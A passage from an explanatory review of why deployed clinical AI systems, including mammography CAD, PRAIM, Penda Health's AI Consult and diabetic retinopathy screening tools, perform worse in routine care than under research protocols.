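# Operational failure of deployed clinical AI: what research protocols control and routine care does not

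## What a research protocol holds constant

Clinical AI systems are programs that learn patterns from medical data and turn a patient's data into something a clinician or patient can act on, such as a diagnosis, a risk estimate, an alarm or a drug dose. Their inputs include mammograms, photographs of the retina, heart tracings, laboratory results from electronic records, and what patients type into a phone. Developers often test a system in a study before hospitals use it. The study follows a research protocol, a written plan that fixes who uses the system, on which equipment, with which software version and on which patients. A condition that the study fixes or checks is a protocol control. Deployment means using the system in routine care, outside a study, where those conditions vary together.

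Medical researchers knew about this problem long before AI. *Can it work?* (Haynes, 1999) describes the British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane's distinction between efficacy, whether a treatment does more good than harm under ideal circumstances, and effectiveness, whether it does so in usual practice. Haynes argued that almost all clinical trials measure efficacy. They select carefully diagnosed patients with no other serious illness, use doctors who are likely to follow instructions, and bring in extra staff. In ordinary care, doctors often prescribe a treatment wrongly and patients typically take less than half of it.

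An AI system's output depends on data that the clinic produces, so a clinic with different cameras and habits is in effect using a somewhat different product. A drug, by contrast, is at least the same tablet in a trial and in routine care.

### From data to action

Using a hypothetical system that scores chest X-rays for a lung disease involves eight steps. A radiographer positions the patient and takes the picture (acquisition). The hospital network sends the file to the computer that runs the model, possibly in a company's data centre (transfer). Software crops and rescales the picture (processing). The model produces a number, for example from 0 to 100 (score), and the system flags the case if that number is above a preset cut-off (threshold). The flag appears on a screen or a worklist (display). A clinician decides whether to order a further scan (decision), and if one is ordered, the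 patient either turns up for it or stays at home (follow-through). Most of the effort in building such a system goes into the score.

Real chains can be longer. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes Oralytics, a dental trial in which software chose when to send people phone messages about brushing their teeth. Sensors in an electric toothbrush recorded each session, but the data reached the cloud only if the participant docked the brush properly. A controller program then combined the data with records of app use, an algorithm decided whether to send a message, and the controller scheduled any message on the participant's phone.

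The trial team expected links to break. The algorithm always prepared a schedule 70 days ahead, the length of a participant's time in the trial, so that people would still get messages if fresh data stopped coming. If the selection procedure failed, the system sent each message with a probability of one half. Staff also checked every day how many messages each person was getting, and called the engineers if the number looked too high or too low. The main trial had 70 participants, who joined about five at a time. A health service would probably struggle to do that daily check for 70,000 people.

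Most studies have some version of these safeguards. The table gives the usual control at each step and what tends to replace it.

| Step | Usual control in a study | Routine care |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Trained operators, specified equipment, a minimum picture quality | Whoever is on shift, whatever the clinic owns, pictures of every quality |
| Transfer | A connection that technical staff set up and test at each site | A shared network with outages |
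| Processing | The same preparation of the data everywhere | Settings and scanner software that differ by site and year |
| Score | One frozen version of the model | Updates on the vendor's timetable |
| Threshold | A cut-off suited to the study's patients | The same cut-off on different patients |
| Display | A screen that users have practised with | One more alert among many |
| Decision | A written rule for what follows a flag | Judgement, habit and time pressure |
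| Follow-through | Reminders, and study staff who call | The patient's own time, money and memory |

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, a checklist for reports of randomised trials of AI, developed through a survey of 103 experts and other interested parties and a two-day meeting. Half of its 14 items concern working conditions that a research protocol can hold constant: the minimum standard for input data, the hardware and software at each site, the version of the algorithm, how staff acquired the data, how they handled poor or missing data, what skills users needed, and how the output entered into decisions. The item on poor-quality data first received 77% of the vote at the meeting, below the 80% needed for inclusion, and passed with 97% after rewording.

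Trial reports have been patchy on these points. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) checked 65 randomised trials against the list. Nearly all (97%) reported how the team acquired and selected its data, but only 74% reported which inputs were acceptable, 63% how poor-quality inputs were handled, and 20% the algorithm's version. These figures measure reporting, and a team may well freeze its software without mentioning it. But when a report omits these details, a hospital that buys the product can't tell whether it is getting the version from the trial, or how many poor-quality images the researchers set aside. The second gap is serious because, as *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions* points out, evaluators need the input criteria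 to tell a system that works only in ideal conditions from one robust enough for ordinary clinics.

Randomised trials are also rare. Radiology Business' *Fewer than 30% of FDA-cleared AI devices share key safety, adverse event* covers a review of 691 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. Only 1.6% of the device summaries included data from randomised trials, and 7.7% had data from prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time. In a retrospective study, developers run the model on stored data. This controls most of the chain by leaving it out, since there is no operator to train, no clinician in a hurry and no patient to call back.

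### Four kinds of failure

Sometimes the system gives no output because the image is too poor to grade, the file never arrives or a laboratory value is missing. Sometimes it flags a healthy person or misses a sick one. A correct output can also go unused if a clinician dismisses the alert or the patient skips the follow-up scan. Or it can come too late. For example, a doctor may have started treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before the system's warning arrives.

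The standard definitions cover operational failures unevenly. Liu and colleagues use "performance error" for both a wrong prediction and the inability to produce one. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Kale, Hogg and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition of AI error that includes timing, but only for inaccurate outputs that people notice too late. That definition excludes a correct answer that arrives after the decision.

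*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a five-stage pathway from a flaw in the data to patient harm. At one stage, staff may accept, question, delay or ignore the output. The pathway also allows for cases in which every recommendation is correct but there are too many for the referral clinic to handle, so some patients are seen too late.

A study's headline figure can depend heavily on which kinds of failure it counts. Suppose 100 people with the lung disease have an X-ray, 20 of the X-rays are ungradable, and the system flags 90% of the other 80, or 72 people. If a quarter of those 72 never come back for the scan, 54 get it. A study that excluded ungradable X-rays and did not track patients after the flag would report that the system catches 90% of cases, even though a clinic using the same model had followed up only 54% of them.

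Studies seldom collect the data needed for this calculation. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, covered 11 studies. Three reported errors or malfunctions, mostly in passing, involving image quality, software glitches or participants excluded for technical reasons. None reported how often clinicians agreed with the system or overrode it.

### Accuracy and dataset shift in ten patients

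The usual measures of accuracy concern wrong outputs. Suppose the invented X-ray study has ten participants. Four have the disease according to the reference standard, the best available answer about each case, which here is an expert's reading of a CT scan. Their scores are 80, 75, 70 and 40. The six healthy people score 60, 35, 35, 25, 20 and 10. The threshold, or operating point, is 50. The hospital then updates its X-ray software, which makes the images brighter and raises every score by 20.

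| Measure | What it is | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the disease whom the system flags | 3 of 4 (75%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Specificity | Share of people without it whom the system does not flag | 5 of 6 (83%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged people who have the disease | 3 of 4 (75%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| AUC | Share of sick–healthy pairs in which the sick person scores higher | 23 of 24 (0.96) | 23 of 24 (0.96) |

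AUC (area under the curve) runs from 0.5, which is chance, to 1, which is perfect ranking. It ignores the threshold, so anyone who watches only the AUC will miss that the update has raised the number of people the clinic must scan from four to seven. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern, in which a model may keep ranking patients correctly while the share above the treatment threshold changes substantially. One of its examples is a mammography software update that tripled the recall rate, the share of screened people called back for further tests.

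Dataset shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a model and the data it now receives. Drift is dataset shift that develops over time. Rotalinti and colleagues, writing for an expert group at the UK's medicines and devices regulator, classify drift by which probability has changed. X denotes the model's inputs and y the outcome it predicts.

- Covariate drift is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs. The brighter X-rays are a case of it. So is a fading bulb in the light box that a clinic uses to test eyesight.
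- Target drift is a change in P(y), how common the outcome is, as when COVID-19 pushed up rates of pneumonia.
- Concept drift is a change in P(y|X), the outcome that goes with a given input. If doctors revise the criteria for a disease, the same blood result may now count as illness.

Target drift can make a system much less useful even when its sensitivity and specificity have not changed. In the study, 40% of people had the disease, and the positive predictive value was 75%. If the original system is used in a screening programme where 40 in 1,000 people have the disease, it flags 30 of those 40 and one in six of the 960 healthy people, which is 160. Only 30 of the 190 people flagged are ill, so the positive predictive value falls to about 16%. A clinician who finds that five in six alerts are false may reasonably start to ignore them, including the correct ones.

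### How departures compound

Suppose the system can help a patient only if the operator is trained, the image is readable, the connection works, the software is the version used in the study, and the patient comes back. If each of these five conditions holds in 95% of cases, and they are independent, all five hold in about 77% of cases (0.95⁵). For all five to hold in 95% of cases, each would have to hold in about 99%.

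Operational problems are usually not independent of one another. A clinic that is short of money may well have an old camera, a slow connection, temporary staff and a long wait for follow-up all at once. Patients' problems can also occur together. Someone with no reliable phone is harder to remind about an appointment and harder to reach with the result.

The share of cases in which all five conditions hold depends on whether the failures cluster at the same clinics. Suppose there are 20 clinics of equal size and each condition fails in 5% of all cases, which is one clinic's worth. If the five conditions fail at five different clinics, all five hold in 75% of cases. If they all fail at the same clinic, all five hold in 95%. This higher average is easy to misread, because the system works at 19 clinics and never works at the other, and the average doesn't show which group a particular clinic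 is in.

An overall accuracy figure is weak evidence about any particular clinic. Kale and colleagues distinguish a single error from a "failure mode", a tendency to malfunction under certain conditions, and warn that a device can perform well overall while its performance for particular groups of patients remains unknown. Trials are poorly suited to finding this out. Of those Martindale and colleagues reviewed, 60% took place at a single centre, so they couldn't measure differences between centres.

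### Two diagnoses

One explanation for why a system does well in its study but badly afterwards, and the more familiar one, is that the model learned from too few hospitals, machines and kinds of patient to handle ordinary variety. The remedy is broader data. According to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, many critiques of AI devices concentrate on how representative and diverse their training and validation data are. Rotalinti and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that looks for early signs of Alzheimer's disease in speech. It is trained on native English speakers from one region, then used nationally, where it starts to flag healthy people with other accents. Training clinic staff would not fix this problem.

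The other answer is that working conditions are at fault. On this view, the model works well enough under the study's controls, but the clinic lacks them. The remedy is to restore them by training operators, checking quality while the patient is still in the room, giving warning before software updates, and phoning patients who don't return. One argument for this view is that more training data would do little to help when a file never arrives or nobody opens an alert.

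The two diagnoses lead to different predictions. If the model is brittle, retraining it on data from the failing clinics should help even without changes at the clinics. If the conditions are at fault, the same model should work again once the controls are restored. In practice the two are often hard to tell apart, because several things change together and nobody records them all. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* warns that even in a trial, vague instructions to users can leave it unclear whether an error came from the AI system or from a person who departed from the procedure. Some failures fit both diagnoses equally well. For example, one can blame the failure on brighter X-rays on a model that is too sensitive to brightness, or on a hospital that changed its software without checking the threshold.

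Developers pay for broader data each time they retrain, while clinics pay for trained operators, decent cameras and phone calls to patients for as long as they use the system.

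## Computer-aided mammography from 1998 and the habits of clinicians

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a medical image so that a radiologist will recheck them. CAD for mammograms became the first clinical AI in wide use. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first system, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, in June 1998. It scanned X-ray film with a laser, searched the image for suspicious spots, and showed its marks on a monitor. SPIE's *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography* describes the search as using a built-in neural network.

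In announcing the approval, the FDA (1998) cited the manufacturer's clinical studies, which covered more than 40,000 mammograms. Radiologists found about 80 of every 100 cancers without the software and almost 88 with it. The agency estimated that about half of the 20 cancers missed without the software had suspicious features that the radiologist had overlooked, while the other half looked benign. The gain of almost eight cancers would be most of the roughly ten that were overlooked. To get that gain, a radiologist has to look at every mark the software makes and pick out the few that matter.

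The agency also described an order of work in which the radiologist reads the film as usual, switches on the software, and then checks the marked areas on the film. A radiologist who starts with the marks may search the rest of the film less carefully. It was up to radiologists to keep to this order, even on busy days.

### What a reading study controls

In a reading study, radiologists interpret a fixed set of stored images with and without the software, and researchers score their answers against a reference standard. The researchers usually add cancer cases to the set because an ordinary screening sample would contain very few.

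*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports a study in which 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms that screening had passed as clear. Of these, 31 came from women whose cancer appeared before their next screening. CAD raised the rate at which the radiologists spotted cancer from 32% to 42%, and the rate at which they wrongly recalled healthy women from 17% to 24%. That is about two extra false alarms for each extra cancer found, in a group where a quarter of the women had cancer. In ordinary American screening at the time, about 5.5 women in 1,000 did. If the detection and false recall rates were the same there, CAD would cause roughly 130 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found.

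Readers also pay attention differently in a study. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document for manufacturers, warns that readers may change their behaviour because they know that no patient's care depends on their answer. They may also guess that the test set contains many cancers and look harder.

Studies of the software arrange readings in ways that clinics do not, and the timing and order can make the software look better than it is. If radiologists read each case alone and then again with the marks, some of the improvement may come from the extra time. They may also hold back on the first reading because they know a second is coming. To prevent this, the guidance suggests randomly choosing some cases to have no second reading and revealing which ones only after the first. Another design has radiologists read the same cases in two sessions at least four weeks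 apart, so that they forget the images.

### Ordinary clinics, 1998 to 2009

In 2001, US radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports these figures and estimates that CAD cost the country more than $400 million a year.

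In 2007, a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published the first large study of CAD in ordinary clinics. The team examined 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states, according to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007). Seven of the facilities started using CAD during the study, so the team could compare their results before and after.

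Specificity at those seven facilities fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could easily be chance, since only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer. Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed (4.15 before, 4.20 after). Fenton's team estimated that for each additional cancer found through CAD, 156 women had a false recall and 14 had an unnecessary biopsy. Applying the reading study's percentages to a screening population gives a similar figure, 130 false alarms per additional cancer, so the change in case mix alone could explain much of the disappointing result.

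The study by Lehman and colleagues had a larger sample than Fenton's first study and newer, digital equipment. It compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, from 323,973 women at 66 facilities, but did not report biopsy rates. Fenton's team did a second study between these two, with 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, which NEJM Clinician summarised.

| Study | Years of data | Recall rate, without and with CAD | Specificity, without and with CAD | Sensitivity, without and with CAD |
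|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton, 2007 | 1998–2002 | 10.1%, 13.2% | 90.2%, 87.2% | 80.4%, 84.0% |
| Fenton, 2011 | 1998–2006 | 8.4%, 8.9% | 91.9%, 91.4% | No change |
| Lehman, 2015 | 2003–2009 | 9.1%, 8.7% | 91.4%, 91.6% | 87.3%, 85.3% |

The harm to specificity shrank and then disappeared, but no benefit appeared. Radiologists may plausibly have learned to dismiss the marks. They had good reason to, since they saw about 2,000 false marks for every mark on a real cancer, compared with about 18 in the reading study with 120 cases. But the software and equipment also changed over those years, and the three studies used different comparisons, so the trend is only suggestive.

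Lehman and colleagues also looked at 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 89.6% without CAD and 83.3% with it. This may be over-reliance, meaning that a clinician accepts the software's marks, or the absence of marks, instead of checking. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier reading experiment in which radiologists were less likely to act on a visible lesion if CAD had left it unmarked. The result is worrying because CAD was meant to catch what people overlook, though Lehman and colleagues advise caution because it comes from a subgroup and radiologists may have used CAD more on difficult cases.

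### Was the old software too weak?

Defenders of CAD replied that the problem was the software of the day. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, argued that CAD would become increasingly important, but that its designers first had to give some issues more attention. R2 did improve its product, and one later version made 20% fewer marks, according to Diagnostic Imaging, although the company tested it on data from the trials behind the original approval. The FDA now discourages such reuse because developers can end up tuning software to test data they already know.

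The reply is strong, since asking for more discipline is unlikely to help much if a radiologist must reject 2,000 marks to find one cancer. Still, weak software doesn't explain everything. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reported a British trial of 31,057 women in which one radiologist with CAD performed about as well as two without it. This comparison differs from Fenton's because CAD took the place of a second radiologist. The result does suggest that the software's value depended on what people used it for.

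Modern systems learn which features matter from very large collections of images, while the older ones relied largely on features that engineers had specified. If weak software was the main problem, the modern systems should do better in ordinary clinics.

### PRAIM: better software and a free choice

The largest test so far is PRAIM, a study inside Germany's national screening programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 463,094 women followed at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal in Germany, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI for each examination. If at least one did, the examination went into the AI group. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the software.

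The AI group had 6.7 cancers found per 1,000 women, 17.6% more than the 5.7 in the other group (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was no worse with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3 without it.

The software tagged a little over half of examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist and had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The safety net stayed hidden until a radiologist judged the examination clear, when an alert appeared with the suspicious area outlined. The FDA had described the same order in 1998, but here the software enforced it. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds on 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Longer follow-up will show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts marked cancers.

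The "normal" tag, by contrast, was visible before radiologists opened the images. Some read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, because the AI viewer at first couldn't zoom in on all four images at once and annotations did not transfer well between viewers when colleagues met to discuss a case. This unexpected switching left the AI group with too many easy cases, and the researchers had to change their analysis while the study was running.

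Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for radiologists' choice of viewer by giving the most weight to examinations where the pair of radiologists, given the AI's tag, was about equally likely to use either viewer. The weighting greatly affected the recall result. Before it, the recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without, and the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The adjustment looks sensible, and they ran many checks on it, including a placebo comparison that showed no effect, as it should. But weighting can only correct for recorded factors, so bias remains if a radiologist switched viewers because of something in the image that the tag did not capture.

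Because radiologists could choose freely, the result also mostly describes those who moved between the two viewers. A hospital that makes AI compulsory will include radiologists like those who avoided it in PRAIM, and they may use it badly or ignore it. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, rate the certainty of PRAIM and similar non-randomised studies as very low for this sort of reason. The direction of the effect is probably right, since a large randomised trial in Sweden also found more cancers with AI.

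PRAIM's figures also contain a hint of over-reliance. Among examinations that the AI had tagged as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 with the AI viewer (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in 107,164 without it (0.23 per 1,000). The numbers are small and the radiologists chose which examinations to read with the viewer, so the difference may mean nothing, but it is also what one would expect if radiologists look less carefully at images that software has already called normal. The typical reading time in the AI viewer was 16 seconds for an examination tagged as normal and 30 seconds for one with no tag or alert, though easy cases are quicker to read anyway.

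### What happens when the AI is switched off

Clinicians who get used to the software may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can outline possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The study included only examinations done without AI, in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

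Doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points is roughly 1.5 to 10.5, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The drop in detection may still have another cause. The study compared two periods, and the centres did far more colonoscopies in the second, about 1,380 counting those with and without AI. Tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths. The patients may also have differed between the periods. There were only 19 doctors, all very experienced, and three months seems a short time for an expert to lose a skill. A change of habit is easier to believe, such as waiting for the outline to appear instead of scanning the whole picture. Separating these explanations would require a trial that randomly assigns doctors to work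 with or without AI and tests them unaided at intervals.

The distinction matters to a hospital because clinicians may regain a habit after a few unaided sessions but need retraining to regain a lost skill. Either way, reading mammograms without the software during an outage becomes more dangerous than reading them unaided was before the hospital bought the system.

### Coaching in Nairobi

Radiologists using CAD faced too many marks, whereas clinicians at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, ignored warnings that were mostly good. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the network's system, AI Consult. A large language model (a program trained on text, here OpenAI's GPT-4o) checks the clinician's notes during the visit. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice that the clinician may open, and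 red for a serious problem that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. The clinician can then change the plan or keep it.

Penda had already learned from early tests that the model could run too late in a visit. It ran when a patient was about to leave for the pharmacy or laboratory, and by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and it was awkward to take back. An earlier version that clinicians had to request reached only about 60% of visits. The new version ran automatically whenever a clinician finished a section of the notes.

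In early 2025 Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult and ran the system in silent mode for the other half. The study covered 39,849 visits. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of some part of the notes was still red. At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so displaying the warnings had made little difference.

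Penda then began what it calls active deployment. Respected colleagues in each clinic gave weekly coaching, managers showed clinicians how their rates ranked against their peers', and staff who used the tool well got recognition. Coaches also asked clinicians to write notes during the visit instead of afterwards, which was a big change for some. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among the others.

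Independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from. The error rates below are approximations calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avert one error.

| Type of error | Error rate without AI, coaching period | Error rate with AI, coaching period | Relative reduction before coaching | Relative reduction during coaching |
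|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 17% | 32% |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 4% | 13% |

Before coaching, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough to be chance. This is fairly good evidence that the same kind of model can be nearly useless or quite useful depending on how people work with it. It doesn't isolate the effect of coaching, because during the first month engineers also adjusted the alerts and fixed a serious delay, bringing the average response under three seconds. Penda did not randomise the coaching, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from each change.

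There are other reasons for caution. OpenAI funded the study, and OpenAI staff took part in the analysis. The physicians rated written notes, so a tool that prompts fuller notes may improve the ratings more than the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. That difference could be due to chance, and most patients did not respond.

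Korom and colleagues also found that clinicians with AI Consult improved even before an alert appeared in a visit. The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the group without the tool. This looks like learning, the opposite of the Polish result. Penda did not remove the tool to see whether the improvement lasted.

### What it costs to restore control

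Penda's results suggest that a clinic can bring clinicians' behaviour partly back under control, at least during seven weeks of coaching. Doing this for 57 people took daily data on thousands of model outputs, coaches in every clinic and managers willing to show clinicians their own figures. The tenth of clinicians who left the most warnings unresolved still slipped back towards the end. It is not known whether the others will sustain their improvement once the coaching stops.

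Aiming for a left-in-red rate of zero would also be a mistake. When the final diagnosis warning was red, the physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits, compared with 21% when it was green. The warnings are informative, but the physicians found no diagnostic error in more than half of the red visits. Coaching that rewards clinicians just for clearing alerts could replace neglect of the warnings with over-reliance on them. A better measure would be how often clinicians are right when they disagree with the software, though it costs more because experts have to review cases.

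Software can impose some controls more easily than a coach can. PRAIM's safety net got radiologists to commit to a reading before they saw an alert, without a supervisor present. This should also help preserve their skill, since they keep reading for themselves. The alternative, regular sessions without AI, would miss more disease. If PRAIM's difference of one cancer per 1,000 women is real, a programme that screens 100,000 women and reads a tenth of their mammograms without AI would find about ten fewer cancers. Having radiologists read first and then see the AI's result avoids most of that loss, but it takes up radiologists' time, which hospitals often buy AI to save.

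## Retinal screening from 2016: cameras, operators and unusable images

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness among people of working age, and treatment works best when doctors catch the disease early. Screening programmes photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, ideally every year. A trained grader checks each photograph for signs such as small bleeds and fatty deposits, and refers patients with more than mild disease to an eye specialist.

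In 2016 a Google team led by Varun Gulshan reported that a neural network could grade stored photographs for diabetic retinopathy. Its AUC on one test set was 0.991, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. In *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, Nunez do Rio, Nderitu and colleagues (2022) give the network's sensitivity as 90.3% and its specificity as 98.1%. They add that most retinal algorithms of the period were trained on photographs that clinic staff took with tabletop cameras after dilating the patient's pupils with eye drops.

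The results of mammography software depended a lot on how radiologists used its marks. Some retinal systems give a diagnosis without a human reader, so their results depend more on the person operating the camera.

### What the IDx-DR trial controlled

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that could make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe the trial behind the decision, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care practices. The company that makes the system paid for it. The protocol controlled most of the steps between the patient and the result:

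- Patients had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy and no symptoms such as persistent blurred vision.
- The operators were practice staff who had never photographed an eye. They had four hours of standard training, which covered what to do when the software rejected a picture.
- Every site used the same model of tabletop camera and took two pictures of each eye.
- Software checked focus, colour, exposure and field of view within seconds, while the patient was still at the camera.
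- If the pictures failed the check, the operator could try again, up to three attempts in all.
- If all three attempts failed, the operator dilated the patient's pupils with drops and had three more.
- An outside company locked the software before the trial and kept the manufacturer away from it until the end.

Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. The system gave a result for 96.1% of participants, but only 65% got one at the first attempt, and about 24% needed dilating drops. A clinic with the same camera and no drops might get no result for roughly a quarter of its patients.

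An almost identical version of the system had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory. The fall of ten percentage points in the trial was partly due to a change in the reference standard. In the laboratory study, experts had set the standard by reading the same pictures as the software. In the trial, specialist photographers took wide-field stereo pictures covering more than twice the area of retina, so the experts could see disease outside the software's view. Abràmoff and colleagues also list the lower quality of the practice staff's pictures as a likely cause.

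The 87.2% leaves out 33 people whose pictures the software rejected even after the drops. Ten of them had the disease. If those ten count as missed, the system found 173 of 208 cases, or 83%. If they count as found, because a patient without a result should see an eye doctor anyway, the figure is 88%. The difference is small only because retakes and drops left few people without a result.

### A practice where almost nobody had the disease

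Kanagasingam, Xiao and colleagues tested a different system for six months at a practice in Western Australia (*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*, 2018). Two nurses, trained over one to two weeks, photographed 193 patients. The software flagged 17 of them, and an ophthalmologist who read the same images judged that only two needed referral.

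The model performed about as well as it had in the laboratory, with a specificity of 92% compared with 93% on stored images. The main difference was that about a third of the people in the image databases had the disease, compared with 1% of the patients at the practice. If a third of the practice's 193 patients had had the disease and the software had found them all, the same specificity would have produced about ten false alarms, and 86% of the patients it flagged would have had the disease, instead of 12%.

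Six of the 15 false alarms came from drusen, pale deposits that look like the fatty deposits of retinopathy. Others came from images with reflections off a dirty lens or uneven light at the edge, which the software's quality check had let through. More training images might help with drusen, but cleaning the lens is the easier way to deal with reflections.

Kanagasingam and colleagues recommend that an ophthalmologist review flagged images before the practice refers a patient. At this practice, the ophthalmologist would have reviewed images from fewer than one patient in ten. The study provides almost no evidence about sensitivity because there were only two cases to find.

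### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, of whom 200 are retinal specialists. Half of these doctors work in Bangkok, and most patients live at least 100 km from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually practise, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. Nurses in local clinics photographed patients' eyes and emailed the pictures to a specialist, often in batches covering several weeks. The specialist's reply typically took another week or two.

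Google's system could in principle give an answer in ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use it at 11 clinics and interviewed them. The software rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) describes the conditions that led to these rejections.

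Many nurses took photographs in rooms with poor lighting that they could not properly darken. Pupils narrow in a bright room, so less light reaches the retina and parts of the picture come out dark. The nurses also photographed dozens of patients an hour, which left two or three minutes for each and little time for another attempt. Google's developers had trained the model on high-quality pictures and set it to reject unclear ones, a sensible precaution against wrong answers.

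Each image then had to be uploaded to the cloud, which took 60 to 90 seconds according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. Uploading one image of each eye took two to three minutes per patient, about as long as the nurse had for the whole visit, and every retake added another upload. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

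Patients with a rejected image were told to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. For someone without a car, this could mean losing a day's work. Nurses were frustrated by these referrals when they believed the eye was healthy.

These problems made one another worse. The more pictures needed retaking, the more a slow connection mattered, because each retake took longer than the few seconds it took in the IDx-DR trial. Observation and interviews can't show how many rejections were due to lighting and how many to haste, so it is hard to say which fix would have helped most.

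Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that the team changed its protocol so that eye specialists reviewed each rejected image alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel. This spared patients unnecessary trips but took up the time of the specialists the system was supposed to relieve.

A national programme would also have to cope with more kinds of camera. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* lists seven models that Thai screening sites used in 2015 and 2017, with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels.

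### Operators and handheld cameras

Training camera operators once may not be enough. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* covers a 2024 study at Temple University in Philadelphia, where 42.5% of photographs from nine primary care sites were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from two eye clinics. A photographer trained in eye imaging took the pictures at the eye clinics, and medical assistants took them in primary care. All of them had been shown how to use the camera, but some primary care pictures showed an eyelid or curtains. Madelyn Class, who led the study, suspected that some operators were rushed, out of practice or no longer interested, and concluded that someone would have to keep checking each photographer's work.

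The IDx-DR operators did much better with only four hours of training, but they also had dilating drops and a fixed routine for retakes, and they knew they were in a trial. The retake routine is the most likely explanation for the difference, though the comparison doesn't prove it, because the two groups of patients may also have differed.

Nunez do Rio and colleagues studied retinal screening with almost none of the controls of a research protocol. Field workers in India went from house to house at 20 sites and used a handheld camera to photograph people with diabetes through undilated pupils. A commercial algorithm trained on images of dilated eyes then graded images of 20,489 eyes from 11,199 patients.

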